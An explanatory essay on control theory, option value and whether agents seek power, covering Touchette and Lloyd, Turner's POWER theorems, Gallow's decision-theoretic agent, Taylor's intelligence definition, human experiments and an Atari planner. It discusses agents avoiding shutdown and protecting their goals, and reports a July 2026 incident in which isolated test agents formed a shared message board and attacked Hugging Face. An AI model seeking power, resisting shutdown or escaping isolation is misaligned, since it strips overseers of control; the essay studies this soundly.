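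If we measure variety in bits, eight kinds of weather have 3 bits. A gardener with only two responses has 1 bit, so at least 2 bits remain, and the greenhouse will have at least four different temperatures over the year. If thick walls absorb 1 bit of the weather's variety, four responses could be enough to keep the temperature constant.

The gardener kept her tomatoes at 20 degrees every day only because she had eight responses to choose from. Each response produces 20 degrees in only one kind of weather, so on any given day the other seven would have produced the wrong temperature. She could have frozen the tomatoes on any morning of the year, although a visitor who checked the thermometer every day would see the same number and might think no other temperature was possible.

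The law allows some agents to succeed with only a few responses. Principia Cybernetica Web gives the example of a bacterium, whose only two actions are to increase or decrease its rate of random movement. This is usually enough for it to find food and escape from poisons in complicated surroundings. Passive protection also reduces variety, without the agent having to choose a response. Varied responses matter most when the world would otherwise keep pushing an agent away from its goal.

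In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd show how much a controller also needs to know. Their simplest example works like a lamp with a single button that switches it between on and off. The controller's goal is for the lamp to end up off, and it can either press the button or leave it alone.

If the lamp is equally likely to be on or off, its state has an entropy of 1 bit. A controller that can see the lamp presses the button only when the lamp is on, so the lamp always ends up off and the entropy falls to zero. A controller that can't see the lamp can't reduce the entropy, because the lamp is still equally likely to be on or off whether or not the controller presses the button.

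Touchette and Lloyd prove a general limit:

entropy removed ≤ most that can be removed without looking + information gathered

Each bit of information therefore lets a controller remove at most one extra bit of entropy. If the controller misreads the lamp one time in ten, the lamp ends up on one time in ten, which leaves about 0.47 bits of entropy. The controller has removed about 0.53 bits, which equals the information its readings provide about the lamp.

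Touchette and Lloyd call a system perfectly controllable if, from its present state, the controller can bring about any other state with certainty. The lamp meets this condition because a controller that sees it can always make it end up on or off. If the controller chooses off every evening for a year, the entropy of the outcome is zero, but the controller still has both options. Holding the world to one outcome therefore doesn't have to eliminate the others.

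A controller doesn't always need information to achieve its goal. If the lamp has an "off" button that works in any state, the controller can keep the lamp dark without checking whether it is on. It still has both options if there is also an "on" button, but with only the "off" button it can never turn a dark lamp back on. If the lamp stays dark every evening for a month, someone watching only the lamp can't tell whether the controller could have turned it on.

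*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025), a guide to Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, considers whether anything that brings about a particular outcome must be modelling its environment. The "off" button is a reason for caution, because pressing it turns a device off even if the agent knows nothing about the device's state. A reliable result shows that an agent has gathered information only if nothing could have produced the result blindly.

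### Two kinds of freedom

Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "freedom". A person may be free because nothing stops her from doing what she thinks is best, or because she could just as well do one thing as another.

Suppose a woman always orders the fish at a restaurant that serves twenty dishes. If freedom means being able to do what is best, she is free as long as fish is on the menu, and removing the other nineteen dishes doesn't make her less free. If freedom means that her choice is arbitrary, she wasn't free even with the full menu, because her taste already determined what she would order. If freedom means the number of options she has, removing the nineteen dishes reduces it from twenty to one, whatever she likes to eat.

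People value arbitrary choice for good reasons. Someone who owns a piano can leave it out of tune or use it as a shelf without having to prove that this is the best use for it. An optimiser can choose arbitrarily only between outcomes it ranks equally, so the more finely it ranks outcomes, the less of this freedom it has. But it loses this freedom by having preferences, which don't remove any of its options.

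Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, finds an apparent paradox in combining two accounts of what an agent is. In the first, no short formula can describe an agent's behaviour, and in the second, an agent is an optimiser that makes and carries out plans. An ideal optimiser always does the rational thing, so an observer can predict it, and Kapelko concludes that by the first account it "loses freedom".

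His solution is to treat an agent as its accumulated experience as well as its program, so that nobody could predict it without a full record of its past. He then defines an agent as something that sustains itself by balancing curiosity and empowerment, and admits that this definition rests on "rather weak formal grounds".

The paradox depends on treating freedom as unpredictability. If freedom means having options, an ideal optimiser can be completely predictable and still be completely free. A waiter who writes down "fish" before the woman reaches her table hasn't reduced the number of dishes she could order.

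Optimisers don't have to be predictable at every step, either. Yudkowsky argues that treating something as an optimiser is most useful when we can predict a narrow final result but not the intermediate steps. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can't predict his next move, but she can predict that he will win. Kapelko's solution also doesn't add any options. A prisoner with a long and eventful past may be very hard to predict, but his options are still limited by being in prison.

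### When an optimiser closes its own options

An agent that pursues a goal well will still sometimes close off its own options. The simplest case is when achieving the goal is a final act, like entering room A or giving checkmate.

Even then, the agent may be able to choose when to give up its options. If it has to be in room A by the fifth step and gains nothing by arriving early, it can wait in the hall until the fourth step without loss. If its reward instead shrinks by 5 per cent for every step of delay, waiting three extra steps reduces the reward by about 14 per cent, so the agent has a reason to enter room A and give up its other options as soon as it can.

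A final act can also start something that continues without the agent. Flint observes that people can "tip the world into such a basin and then let go". One of his examples of an optimising system is a tree, which can grow a new trunk even after someone has cut it down at the base. A gardener who plants one too close to her house may therefore be unable to reverse her decision just by cutting it down. If a process returns to its target after every disturbance, the person who started it will also have trouble stopping it when she changes her mind.

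An agent may also give up options through a binding commitment, because the plan works only if those options are gone. Suppose the future surgeon can't afford medical school, and the army offers to pay if she agrees to serve for several years as an army doctor. The army makes the offer only because she won't be free to leave once she has qualified. By signing, she gives up every other job for those years but can now qualify as a doctor. An agent that refuses to give up any option can therefore miss outcomes that require commitment.

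Other options disappear because keeping them takes money or effort. A professional licence lapses if its holder stops paying the annual fee, and people forget a foreign language if they don't practise it. Suppose the agent in the hall is certain that it wants room A and will always want it. The doors to rooms B and C are then worth nothing to it. The agent would let them lock if keeping them unlocked reduced its reward by even a thousandth, but it would have no reason to lock them if keeping them unlocked took nothing from its reward.

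An agent can lose such options without deciding to. Optimisation pushes disorder into whatever the agent doesn't care about, and some of its options may depend on those things. The future surgeon, for example, stops speaking French without choosing to, because the conversation group meets on Tuesday evenings, when she is on the ward.

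## Is keeping options open only a means to other goals?

An agent that is certain it wants room A has no use for the doors to rooms B and C. But if a school-leaver doesn't know yet whether she would enjoy engineering more than teaching, it makes sense for her to keep both careers open until she has tried some of the work. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of postponing a choice until more is known.

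### What the hall is worth

Suppose the agent at the start doesn't know how much it will like any of the rooms. Each room is worth some amount between 0 and 1 to it, all amounts are equally likely, and the rooms' values are independent of each other. A notice in the hall gives the values of rooms A, B and C.

If the agent goes right, it gets room D, which is worth 1/2 on average. If it goes left, it can read the notice and enter the best of three rooms. The best of *n* such values averages *n* ÷ (*n* + 1), so the hall is worth 3/4 on average. The options therefore add 1/4, and the agent should be willing to give up as much as that to go left.

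Without the notice, the agent has to pick a door blindly. Whichever door it picks, the room behind it is worth 1/2 on average, just like room D, so having three doors is worth nothing. A notice that covers only some of the rooms gives a result in between:

| Rooms on the notice | Average value of going left | What the options are worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0 |
| A | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| A and B | 0.708 | 0.208 |
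| A, B and C | 0.75 | 0.25 |

When the notice covers only room A, the agent enters A if its value is above 1/2, and otherwise enters room B without knowing its value. Half the time it gets a room worth 3/4 on average, and half the time a room worth 1/2 on average, which gives 0.625 overall. Each extra room on the notice adds less than the one before.

In this calculation, the hall's value comes entirely from the rooms it leads to and the chance to learn about them before choosing. A student who takes a broad degree but never finds out what engineers or teachers do all day has options that she can't use well. Giving up options can also be the right choice. If the agent learns at the start that room D is worth 0.8, it should go right, because the best room on the left is worth only 0.75 on average.

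Now suppose the agent knows exactly how much it likes each room, but we don't. Its favourite is equally likely to be any of the four, so if it doesn't mind the extra step, there is a 3/4 chance it will go left. We can predict its first move fairly well without knowing its goal.

### Means that suit many goals

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, imagined a machine that took over the Earth's resources to build more computers so that it could prove a famous mathematical conjecture. A machine whose goal was to make paperclips might seek the same resources.

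In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, keep their goals unchanged, improve themselves and acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave a similar list: survival, unchanged goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

Most of the items on Bostrom's list are ways of keeping options open, although the list doesn't include that as a separate item. An agent that no longer exists has no options, and money, tools and knowledge usually let their owner do more. The exception is keeping the same goals. If someone reprogrammed the agent in the hall to want room B instead of room A, it could still enter any of the three rooms, but it would no longer enter A. An agent that wants to end up in A therefore has a reason to protect its goal even when its options aren't at risk.

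Bostrom's thesis claims both that things such as money and technology would help an agent achieve almost any goal and that agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and the philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, treat these claims separately. Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because trying would take too much time and would probably fail.

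Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that even the first claim requires an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. On one possible account, something promotes a goal if it makes success more probable. By that standard, a spare key promotes the goal of getting home, even on days when its owner doesn't need it.

More options don't always help, either. Gallow notes that a longer menu takes longer to read, and that someone with far more choices than her neighbours may face resentment. Defining power as the ability to get what you want with no downside would avoid these cases, but it would also make power useful by definition, in the same sense that Gallow says birthday candles with no downside are useful.

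### Measuring a position by the goals it serves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave instrumental convergence a mathematical form. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure the power of a position, they take many possible goals, work out the best result the agent could get from that position under each goal, and average the results. They write this measure in capitals:

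POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's position, R(s) is the reward for being there, and V* is the largest total reward the agent could expect from there onwards. As before, γ makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over the possible goals. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent is already at s and can't change that reward. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, so the measure doesn't grow without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

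If only the rooms have rewards, with the same random values as before, POWER is 3/4 in the hall and 1/2 in any room. Both figures match those for an agent that can read the full notice, because the POWER calculation assumes that the agent knows what it wants.

POWER, like the measure Ruiz-Serra and colleagues used, is unaffected by the lamp in room A if the goals are only about which room the agent is in. But if each of the lamp's sixteen brightness levels has its own random value, room A scores 16/17, or about 0.94.

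### Why most goals favour the hall

The argument doesn't require random values. Any four different scores, such as 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, can be assigned to the four rooms in 24 ways, each of which is a different goal. Room D gets the top score in 6 of them, and one of the rooms on the left gets it in the other 18, so a patient agent would go left for those 18 goals.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the futures that follow one action include a copy of all the futures that follow another, with different places in the same roles. Then, under some further conditions on the map, the first action is best for at least as many goals as the second, counting every way of reassigning the rewards. The proof pairs each goal that favours going right with one that favours going left. For example, if a goal makes room D the best, swapping the rewards of D and A produces a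 goal that makes A the best. Some goals that favour going left, such as those that put B first, have no partner.

The copy has to be exact, including how long everything takes. Room D is one step from the start and room A is two, so an impatient agent may settle for D. If only the rooms carry rewards, the chance that the agent goes left is 3/4 × γ, or about 0.68 when γ is 0.9. If rewards shrink by more than a third for each step of delay, the agent goes right more often than left, even though the left has three rooms.

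The result changes if goals can also reward being in the hall. Then going left and waiting in the hall is an exact copy of going right and staying in D, so the theorem applies however impatient the agent is.

Another of their theorems avoids the problem of delay by considering agents that care only about their average reward over unlimited time. These agents tend to end up where there are more places to stay. In Pac-Man, for example, a player caught by the ghosts is stuck on one final screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other arrangements of the game. Most ways of assigning rewards to these arrangements favour staying alive, although hardly any of them resemble the real scoring. Turner and colleagues conclude that in many such situations, these agents would avoid being switched off.

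### More POWER can be a detour

POWER measures how useful a position is for achieving goals, but this does not make the theorem true by definition, as a counterexample from Turner and colleagues shows. In it, an agent can go either straight to a junction that leads to two rooms or to a landing that leads to a third room and also to the junction. The landing has a POWER of 3/4, because the agent can reach all three rooms from it, while the junction has a POWER of only 2/3.

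But for two goals in three, an agent does better to go directly to one of the rooms beyond the junction, because going to the landing would waste a step. The landing offers more options but is the better choice for only a third of the goals. An average can be high because agents with a few of the goals gain a lot, even when most agents would rather go elsewhere.

### Options the agent can't find

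POWER also assumes that the agent always chooses the best actions, which can give strange results. For example, a person could win the next lottery by buying the right ticket, but it would be odd to say that she has the power to win it, because she has no way of knowing which ticket to buy.

Turner and colleagues therefore suggest a second version, which uses the best policy the agent knows for each goal. They imagine a world with five possible end points, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one particular action among an enormous number. With the same random values as before, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random scores 1/2. It scores 3/4 once it has learned to reach the three easy end points, and 5/6 if it also discovers the other two.

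This version avoids a problem with empowerment, which rates an expert pilot and a novice in the same aeroplane equally. The expert now scores higher because she can use more of the aeroplane's capabilities. But the score is now an average of how well an agent achieves many different goals. Legg and Hutter's measure is the same kind of average, but over environments. Adding skill to a count of options therefore brings it closer to the goal-based definition.

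### Do trained systems behave this way?

The theorems apply to an agent that always takes the best action and can see everything relevant about its position, in a world with a finite number of positions. Turner and colleagues say that most real tasks don't meet these conditions, and that their results don't prove that a superintelligent machine would seek power.

"Most goals" here also gives equal weight to every way of reassigning the rewards, but people who build machines usually try to specify a good goal. If every customer wants a robot that goes to room D, it doesn't matter that 18 of the 24 possible goals would send it left. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that it may be hard to specify a goal that doesn't reward seeking power in harmful ways.

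Turner has since become more critical of the work, and now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about whether AI systems will do what people intend. He has also written that he misdirected thousands of hours to proving theorems about power because he accepted the common view that training with rewards produces an agent that maximises reward. Rewards adjust a program's behaviour during training, but the resulting program may be far from optimal at collecting reward, and may not be trying to collect it.

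*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a later paper by Turner and Tadepalli, drops the assumption of perfect play and considers ways of making decisions that range from optimal to random. Its argument depends instead on whether someone can redirect the agent to different outcomes by changing its settings, much as a programmer could make Flint's robot carry the ball uphill. Suppose a machine heads for whichever of four rooms is selected on a dial, and three of the rooms are to the left. Even if the machine takes a wrong turn one time in five, it will still usually go left for three of the four settings.

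This is a better starting point for thinking about real systems, but it doesn't explain how training determines the setting. If training nearly always produces the same setting, counting all the possible settings is little help in predicting what the machine will do.

An incident in July 2026 provides some direct evidence. During a test of hacking skills at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another set up a shared message board, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which both study the risks of AI, investigated. One of the researchers, Ajeya Cotra, said the agents had worked hard to get better internet access because it might be useful to the group in general, even when they had no specific plan for using it to cheat.

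Instrumental convergence predicts this behavior, and observing it didn't require assuming perfect play. But this was one incident in which the agents all faced similar tasks, so it can't show how agents with a wide variety of goals would behave. It also fits the view that options are only a means, since the agents sought better access while trying to pass a test.

### What would an agent with random desires do?

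Gallow uses decision theory, the study of rational choice, to approach the question. He imagines a perfectly rational agent called Sia, with desires picked at random from all possible desires. Each way the world could turn out gets a score for how much she wants it. Before we know anything about her, every score has the same average, is equally likely to fall a given distance above or below it, and is independent of the other scores.

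His first result seems to rule out instrumental convergence altogether. If Sia has just two courses of action, she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever they are. For example, she is as likely to prefer leaving the world's computers alone as seizing them.

The four-room example shows why there can still be a bias. Sia is as likely to prefer the complete plan "go left and enter A" as the plan "go right". She goes left three times in four only because three of the four complete plans begin that way.

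In Gallow's example, Sia can take a prize today, which ends the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. If there are five prizes and she can't refuse the last one, four of her five possible plans begin with waiting. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, she waits on the first day with probability 4/5.

Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should make a series of choices. Some think she should pick the best plan at the start and stick to it, while others think she should predict what she will want to do later and choose her first step accordingly. Gallow finds a bias on both views towards first steps that leave her more choices later, though he sees no reason to expect the bias to be equally strong on each.

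Sia also tends to choose actions that leave less to chance. Suppose she can have one of three tickets. The first gives her a known prize, and each of the others gives her one of two different prizes, depending on a coin toss. If her desire for each of the five prizes follows the same bell curve, she picks the first ticket about 37 per cent of the time and each of the others about 32 per cent. Averaging a prize she loves with one she dislikes gives a middling value, so a coin-toss ticket is less likely than the known prize to be either the best or the worst of the three.

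This second bias can work against the items on Bostrom's list. An agent that makes itself more intelligent may not be able to predict what it will do afterwards, so the change could leave more to chance.

Gallow's third bias does match an item on the list, because Sia tends to keep her desires as they are. Suppose she can either change them now, after which she will certainly choose outcome *a*, or keep them and choose later between *a* and *b*. She may also care about whether her desires change, so she has three outcomes to compare, two of which involve keeping her desires. If each outcome is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times in three. This bias is closely related to the bias towards more later choices, because keeping her desires leaves her with a real choice between *a* and *b*. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the broader claim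 that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow finds no general bias towards the rest of Bostrom's list: survival, better thinking, better technology and more resources. In one of his examples, the option that gives Sia more choices also risks her life. She can take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. Each time she survives, she faces the same choice again. If she commits to a plan at the outset, she is much more likely to play, because many more plans begin with playing than with the safe option.

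An agent that tries to keep its options open wouldn't necessarily play, because one time in six it would lose every option. Sia doesn't have that aim, and she leans towards the possibility of further choices only because more plans include it, and so more of the plans she might like best.

Gallow also allows Sia to care about how she reaches an outcome, a possibility that Turner and colleagues' examples mostly leave out. Whether she should gain more options then depends on what she has to do to get them. If she wants to calculate the digits of pi, she may dislike taking any time away from this, even to build a faster computer. If she wants to bring someone milk from the shop as soon as possible, gathering resources first would only delay her.

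Both approaches predict that a patient agent in the four-room example goes left three times in four, but they differ over how far this result extends. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents with optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources, whereas Gallow thinks this depends on the details of each decision. His caution seems justified, since Turner and colleagues' own example of the landing and the junction shows that a position with more options can be worse for most goals.

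Even where there is a bias, it may be small. Gallow gives the example of people who pick a number between one and a billion. They are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are still unlikely to pick either.

### Does an ideal agent want options for themselves?

In the work discussed so far, agents want options because of what they can do with them. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, also seeks options because it has a built-in drive for control.

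Their argument uses Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan. They add a term that measures how far its present policy is from the best one, and show that this term also appears in a formula for estimating empowerment:

estimated empowerment = empowerment − gap between present policy and best policy

The gap is never negative, so the estimate never exceeds the true figure. As Self-AIXI learns, its policy approaches the best one and the gap shrinks to zero, which raises the estimate to its maximum. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that an ideal agent maximises empowerment, and that this leads it to seek positions with many options.

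The conclusion doesn't follow from the formula. The accuracy of the estimate rises to its maximum, but the empowerment of a particular position stays the same, and nothing in the formula makes the agent move to a position with higher empowerment.

Suppose only room A gives a reward. An ideal agent goes left, enters A and stays there forever. Its policy is perfect, so the gap is zero and the estimate of its empowerment is exactly right. Both the estimate and the true figure are 0 bits, because the agent can no longer go anywhere else.

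Hayashi and Takahashi also give a more intuitive argument. An agent has to choose between a region where it can do many things and one where it can do few, and both give the same short-term reward. They say an agent interested only in reward might be indifferent, while one that seeks empowerment would prefer the first region. But an agent that considers later rewards also has a reason to prefer the first region. That is why the hall with a notice has a value of 3/4 and room D only 1/2, even though neither gives any immediate reward.

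Hayashi and Takahashi report no experiments, and they assume unlimited computing power and an agent that can estimate its own empowerment. These assumptions are normal for work on AIXI. The more serious problem is that their mathematics doesn't establish that every ideal agent seeks options for their own sake. Researchers can build an agent that does, as Klyubin and colleagues did with their pole on a cart.

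### Intelligence as gaining useful means

If options and resources help with almost any goal, perhaps we could use them to measure intelligence. Jessica Taylor, who writes about AI and philosophy, proposes that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals, which are goals that help achieve most other goals.

Her main reason is that a test with one fixed goal is unfair to agents with other goals. It would be silly to call a paperclip machine stupid because it makes few staples. But a paperclip machine and a staple machine would both need energy, and a very capable one of either kind might learn to harness the energy of stars. We could therefore compare them by how much energy each controls, without favoring either product. She offers this as a rough definition that may need changing.

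Taylor connects her proposal with the philosopher Nick Land, who describes intelligence as solving problems by producing order in one place. Land says that avoiding probable outcomes is a sign of intelligence, which is close to measuring optimisation by how improbable a result would otherwise have been. Taylor thinks his description is similar in effect to hers, because an agent that wants a very specific outcome will usually need general-purpose means to get it. She also quotes a writer called Insurrealist, who follows Land but defines intelligence, much as Wissner-Gross does, as the ability to maximise future freedom of action.

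Someone can achieve a specific outcome without gaining means to other goals, though. A locksmith who opens a safe in ten seconds with a bent wire has produced a very improbable result without acquiring any energy, money or power along the way.

A critic of Taylor's definition objected that it makes sense only for tasks with several steps. Suppose two agents are in the hall and each has one move left. The first can read the notice and enters the best room, which is worth 3/4 on average. The second can't read and picks a room at random, which is worth 1/2 on average. Both then have no options left and neither has gained resources, so they are equally intelligent under Taylor's definition. Someone who answers a single hard mathematics question correctly also does something intelligent without becoming more powerful.

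Taylor replied that tasks with many steps, such as inventing a technology, matter more. She suggested that we could judge a single answer by its accuracy, but saw that this would underrate a machine that deliberately gives wrong answers. Her worry is fair, but it shows that we still need to know what an agent is trying to do, because we can't tell from a count of its resources whether a wrong answer is a mistake or a lie.

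The definition also has trouble with some unusual goals. Taylor accepts that an agent whose goal is to die as fast as possible would fail to gain most useful means, and so would count as unintelligent. Suppose two machines have the goal of being switched off, and each must solve a difficult puzzle to reach the switch. One solves it in a minute, while the other takes a year and collects tools, money and information along the way. By Taylor's definition, the second machine seems more intelligent, although it was much worse at achieving its goal.

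More ordinary goals cause a milder version of the problem. Taylor expects impatient agents to score badly because they don't invest in energy or technology that would help them later. But someone who has only a week to finish a painting may be right not to spend it earning money, and her low score would reflect her deadline rather than her ability.

A defender could say that we should measure what each machine would gain if it had a different goal. In a reply to a commenter, Taylor considered an agent with one part that holds its goal and another that does everything else. The second part might be able to reach many outcomes, even if the whole agent pursues only one. We could give that part many goals and see how well it achieves them. The machine that solved the puzzle in a minute would probably do better at most of them. This is a sensible test, but it applies the goal-based definition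 to a variety of goals. Gaining useful means would only be evidence of the ability we wanted to measure.

### Valuing freedom for itself

The woman who always orders fish may still prefer a restaurant with twenty dishes. Suppose she is certain she will never order anything else, and a cheaper restaurant that serves only fish makes it equally well. If she still pays extra for the longer menu, she values having a choice for its own sake, or perhaps the feeling of having one. Option value can't explain her preference, because she has nothing left to learn.

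Keeping options open is a means for some agents and an end for others, depending on their goals. We can tell which by whether an agent will give up reward to do it. An agent that seeks empowerment will give up reward to keep the doors to other rooms unlocked, but an agent whose only goal is to reach room A will not.

An agent's reason for wanting freedom doesn't determine how intelligent it is. A student who misses every application deadline may value her freedom for its own sake, but she is still bad at keeping it. The belief that freedom is good in itself may be a reason to protect people's choices, but it isn't a reason to define intelligence as seeking freedom.

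A drive for options could still be useful to an agent that can't calculate what each option is worth. A child, for example, can't list everything she might want in twenty years, or what she will need to get it. If she simply likes being able to do new things, she may pick up useful skills without knowing what they will be for.

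## Do agents that keep more options open achieve more?

If agents with more options nearly always achieved more, the two definitions would rank most agents in the same order, and it would matter less which one we chose. Studies of people and machines suggest that having more options is linked to achieving more in some settings but not in others, and that the link depends a great deal on whether agents have to give something up for those options.

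### When options are free

In the online game Little Alchemy 2, players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time to make new ones. Fire and earth make lava, for example. Players can find 720 elements, but only about one combination in 75 works. Some elements are far more useful than others. A human can lead to 83 further elements, while an alien leads only to a UFO.

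In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) analysed about 4.7 million combinations tried by 29,493 players. They measured how empowering an element is by counting the other elements it leads to, rather than in bits. They compared each combination a player tried with a random alternative to find what predicted the player's choice. Because players didn't know the rules, the researchers trained neural networks on the meanings of the words to estimate what a person might expect each combination to lead to.

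Players preferred combinations that were likely to produce empowering elements. The coefficient for empowerment was 0.38, compared with 0.22 for a preference for elements the player had rarely used. Players were also more likely to keep playing after they had just made an empowering element. They were more likely to stop after a recent success that could not lead to further elements, perhaps because people like to finish on a success.

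Part of this preference is a liking for combinations that work, since a failed combination can't lead to anything. When Brändle and colleagues compared successful choices only with other successful ones, and failures only with failures, the coefficient was 0.08. That analysis used the game's real rules instead of the networks' estimates, so its result isn't strictly comparable with the earlier figure. A third analysis, which controlled for the predicted chance of success, gave 0.12. Players do seem to look for elements that open up more of the game, but the effect is smaller than the earlier figure suggests.

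The effect also depends on knowledge. In a follow-up experiment, 97 people played a simpler version of the game and 98 played the same version with scrambled pictures and nonsense names. The coefficient for empowerment was 0.30 in the first group and slightly below zero in the second. People in the second group couldn't guess what an element might be good for, so they had no way to look for useful ones.

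The analysis explains what players chose, not how well they did, so it doesn't show that players who sought options found more elements. The closest thing to a test of that is a simulation in which each simulated player made 200 attempts. One that favoured empowering combinations found more elements than people did, while one that favoured rarely used elements did only slightly better than chance. But the first simulated player knew the game's rules, which gave it a large advantage over people.

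Another simulated player also knew the rules and chose combinations that would produce something new. It found a new element on every attempt, so no player could have found more. An agent that already knows how to get what it wants gains nothing by also looking for options.

The game also unusually favors players who seek options, because elements are never used up. A player who makes a human can still make an alien afterwards. This is like letting the agent in the four-room example enter room A and still be able to enter B and C.

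Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, report that children and adults are sensitive to how much control they have when they intervene to learn about cause and effect. This makes it more plausible that people care about control outside a single game, but it doesn't show whether they would be right to give something up for more control.

### When options cost something

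In *Keeping Doors Open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) had people play a computer game that showed three doors. Clicking on a door took the player into a room, where each click earned a few cents. Players had 100 clicks, and each change of rooms used one up, leaving fewer for earning money.

In the first experiment, the doors stayed in place for half of the 157 players. For the others, a door shrank by a fifteenth of its width each time the player clicked elsewhere, and disappeared permanently after 15 such clicks. Clicking on a shrinking door restored it to full size.

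All three rooms paid 3 cents a click on average, so the best plan was to pick any room and stay there, which earned about $2.97. A player could keep all three doors open to the end by moving to the next room every seven clicks, but she would then use 15 clicks on doors and earn about $2.55. Keeping the other two rooms available would reduce her earnings by 14 per cent and gain her nothing, because they paid no better than the one she was in.

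Players whose doors could vanish changed rooms more than twice as often as players with permanent doors. They earned 14 per cent less than the best plan would have, compared with 8 per cent less for the other group. Shin and Ariely point out that this doesn't prove the players made a mistake. Nobody had told them what the rooms paid, so they had a good reason to look around, and option value could account for some of the switching.

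Three further experiments greatly weaken that explanation. In the second, with 105 people and 50 clicks each, some players first played a full practice game, and others learned in advance that the three rooms had the same average. Both groups switched somewhat less, but the threat of losing a door still had about the same effect. Players facing that threat gave up on their first room after about 27 clicks, compared with about 10 for players with permanent doors. They were also more likely to visit a room for a single click and go straight back, using three clicks and learning very little.

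In the third experiment, some players lost 3 cents as well as a click each time they changed rooms, while others lost only the click. In the fourth, the rooms paid different amounts (2.5, 3 and 3.5 cents on average), so players had a reason to settle on one. The gap remained each time:

| Experiment | People | Average switches, permanent doors | Average switches, vanishing doors |
|---|---|---|---|
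| First | 157 | 7.5 | 16.7 |
| Third, with practice and two levels of cost | 86 | 5.4 | 13.3 |
| Fourth, unequal rooms | 91 in five groups | 6.1 | 12.8 |

The fourth experiment also tested why people did this. Some players could bring back a vanished door at any time with the same click they would have used to open it, so its vanishing did not reduce their options. They still switched 10.4 times on average, about as often as players who could lose a door for good and much more often than players whose doors never vanished. Shin and Ariely conclude that people dislike watching an option disappear more than they like having it.

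The first three experiments seem to count against the option-based definition, since players paid to keep options and ended up with less money. The fourth gives the definition's defenders a reply, because many of these players may have been reacting to a shrinking picture of a door rather than trying to maximise their freedom. A defender could add that the doors are worthless once the game ends, while the money gives the player more choices outside it, so a player who stayed in one room kept more options open overall.

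That reply is reasonable, but it requires judging the doors by how useful they are. If we only counted options inside the game, the player with three open doors would still rank above the one with an extra 42 cents.

Shin and Ariely cite a 1975 experiment by Catania as evidence that pigeons, like people, prefer flexibility. This preference might have evolved because having options usually helped, but a pigeon that prefers two keys to one doesn't necessarily get more food by having both.

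### A planner that plays Atari

Machines allow a more direct test, since researchers can build an agent that seeks options and see how well it does. *Fractal AI* describes an early attempt, a program that played old Atari video games in 2018. Before each move, it sends a swarm of simulated players, called walkers, forward from the present position. They begin by moving at random, and the program scores each walker at every step:

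score = reward × distance

The reward comes from the game's points. The distance is how much the walker's situation differs from that of another walker picked at random. Walkers with low scores tend to jump to the positions of walkers with higher ones. When time runs out, the program favours the first move that most remaining walkers share.

The distance term spreads the swarm out so that the walkers don't all go after the same points. If one part of the game offers a reward of 6 and another a reward of 2, the swarm is in balance when the first part has three walkers for every one in the second. The program therefore explores several futures at once, with more walkers in those with higher rewards.

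*Fractal AI* reports that, on a set of 50 games, its program beat a professional games tester in 49, the best learning programs in 45 and the best earlier planning programs in all 50. The last figure is too high, because it includes four ties at the highest possible score and Wizard of Wor, where the program scored 99,900 against an earlier planner's 161,640. In *Solving Atari Games Using Fractals And Entropy* (2018), Hernandez Cerezo, Duran Ballester and Baxevanakis also report that on the game Seaquest their program scored 999,999 using 964 simulated steps per move, while a standard planning method scored 3,257 using three million.

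The comparison with learning programs is much less informative. The planner can test moves in an exact copy of the game before choosing one, whereas a learning program relies on what it learned in training. *Fractal AI* calls this comparison "apples-to-bananas". *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Video Game AI* (2018) makes the same point about a similar comparison between other programs, but adds that the learners also had an advantage, because they had trained for hours on each game and the planners hadn't trained at all.

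Later work on Atari treats the two kinds of program as separate approaches. *Width-based Lookaheads with Learnt Base Policies and Heuristics Over the Atari-2600 Benchmark* (2021) notes that planners need a simulator. The games are still hard with one. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the software for these tests, calculates that looking one second ahead could take about 10⁷⁵ simulated steps, far too many for any computer.

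Other planners have since reached some of the same scores. *Fractal AI* counts the game Asterix as solved because the program reached the maximum score of 999,500. *Is Policy Learning Overrated?* (2021) lists the same score for planners of a different design, and only 6,012 for DQN, a well-known learning program. Much of the planners' advantage over DQN in Asterix therefore seems to come from having a simulator. But these other planners also favour simulated situations that contain something new, so their success is compatible with the idea that variety helps a search.

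Hernandez Cerezo and colleagues also chose the settings for each game, including how far ahead to look, "by experimentation and intuition". For some of the games in *Fractal AI*, the program grew one enormous tree of possible games from the opening position instead of playing move by move. It stopped when some path reached a target score, then showed the best path. This is a good way to find a winning game, but the resulting score is closer to the best of many attempts than to the score of a first attempt.

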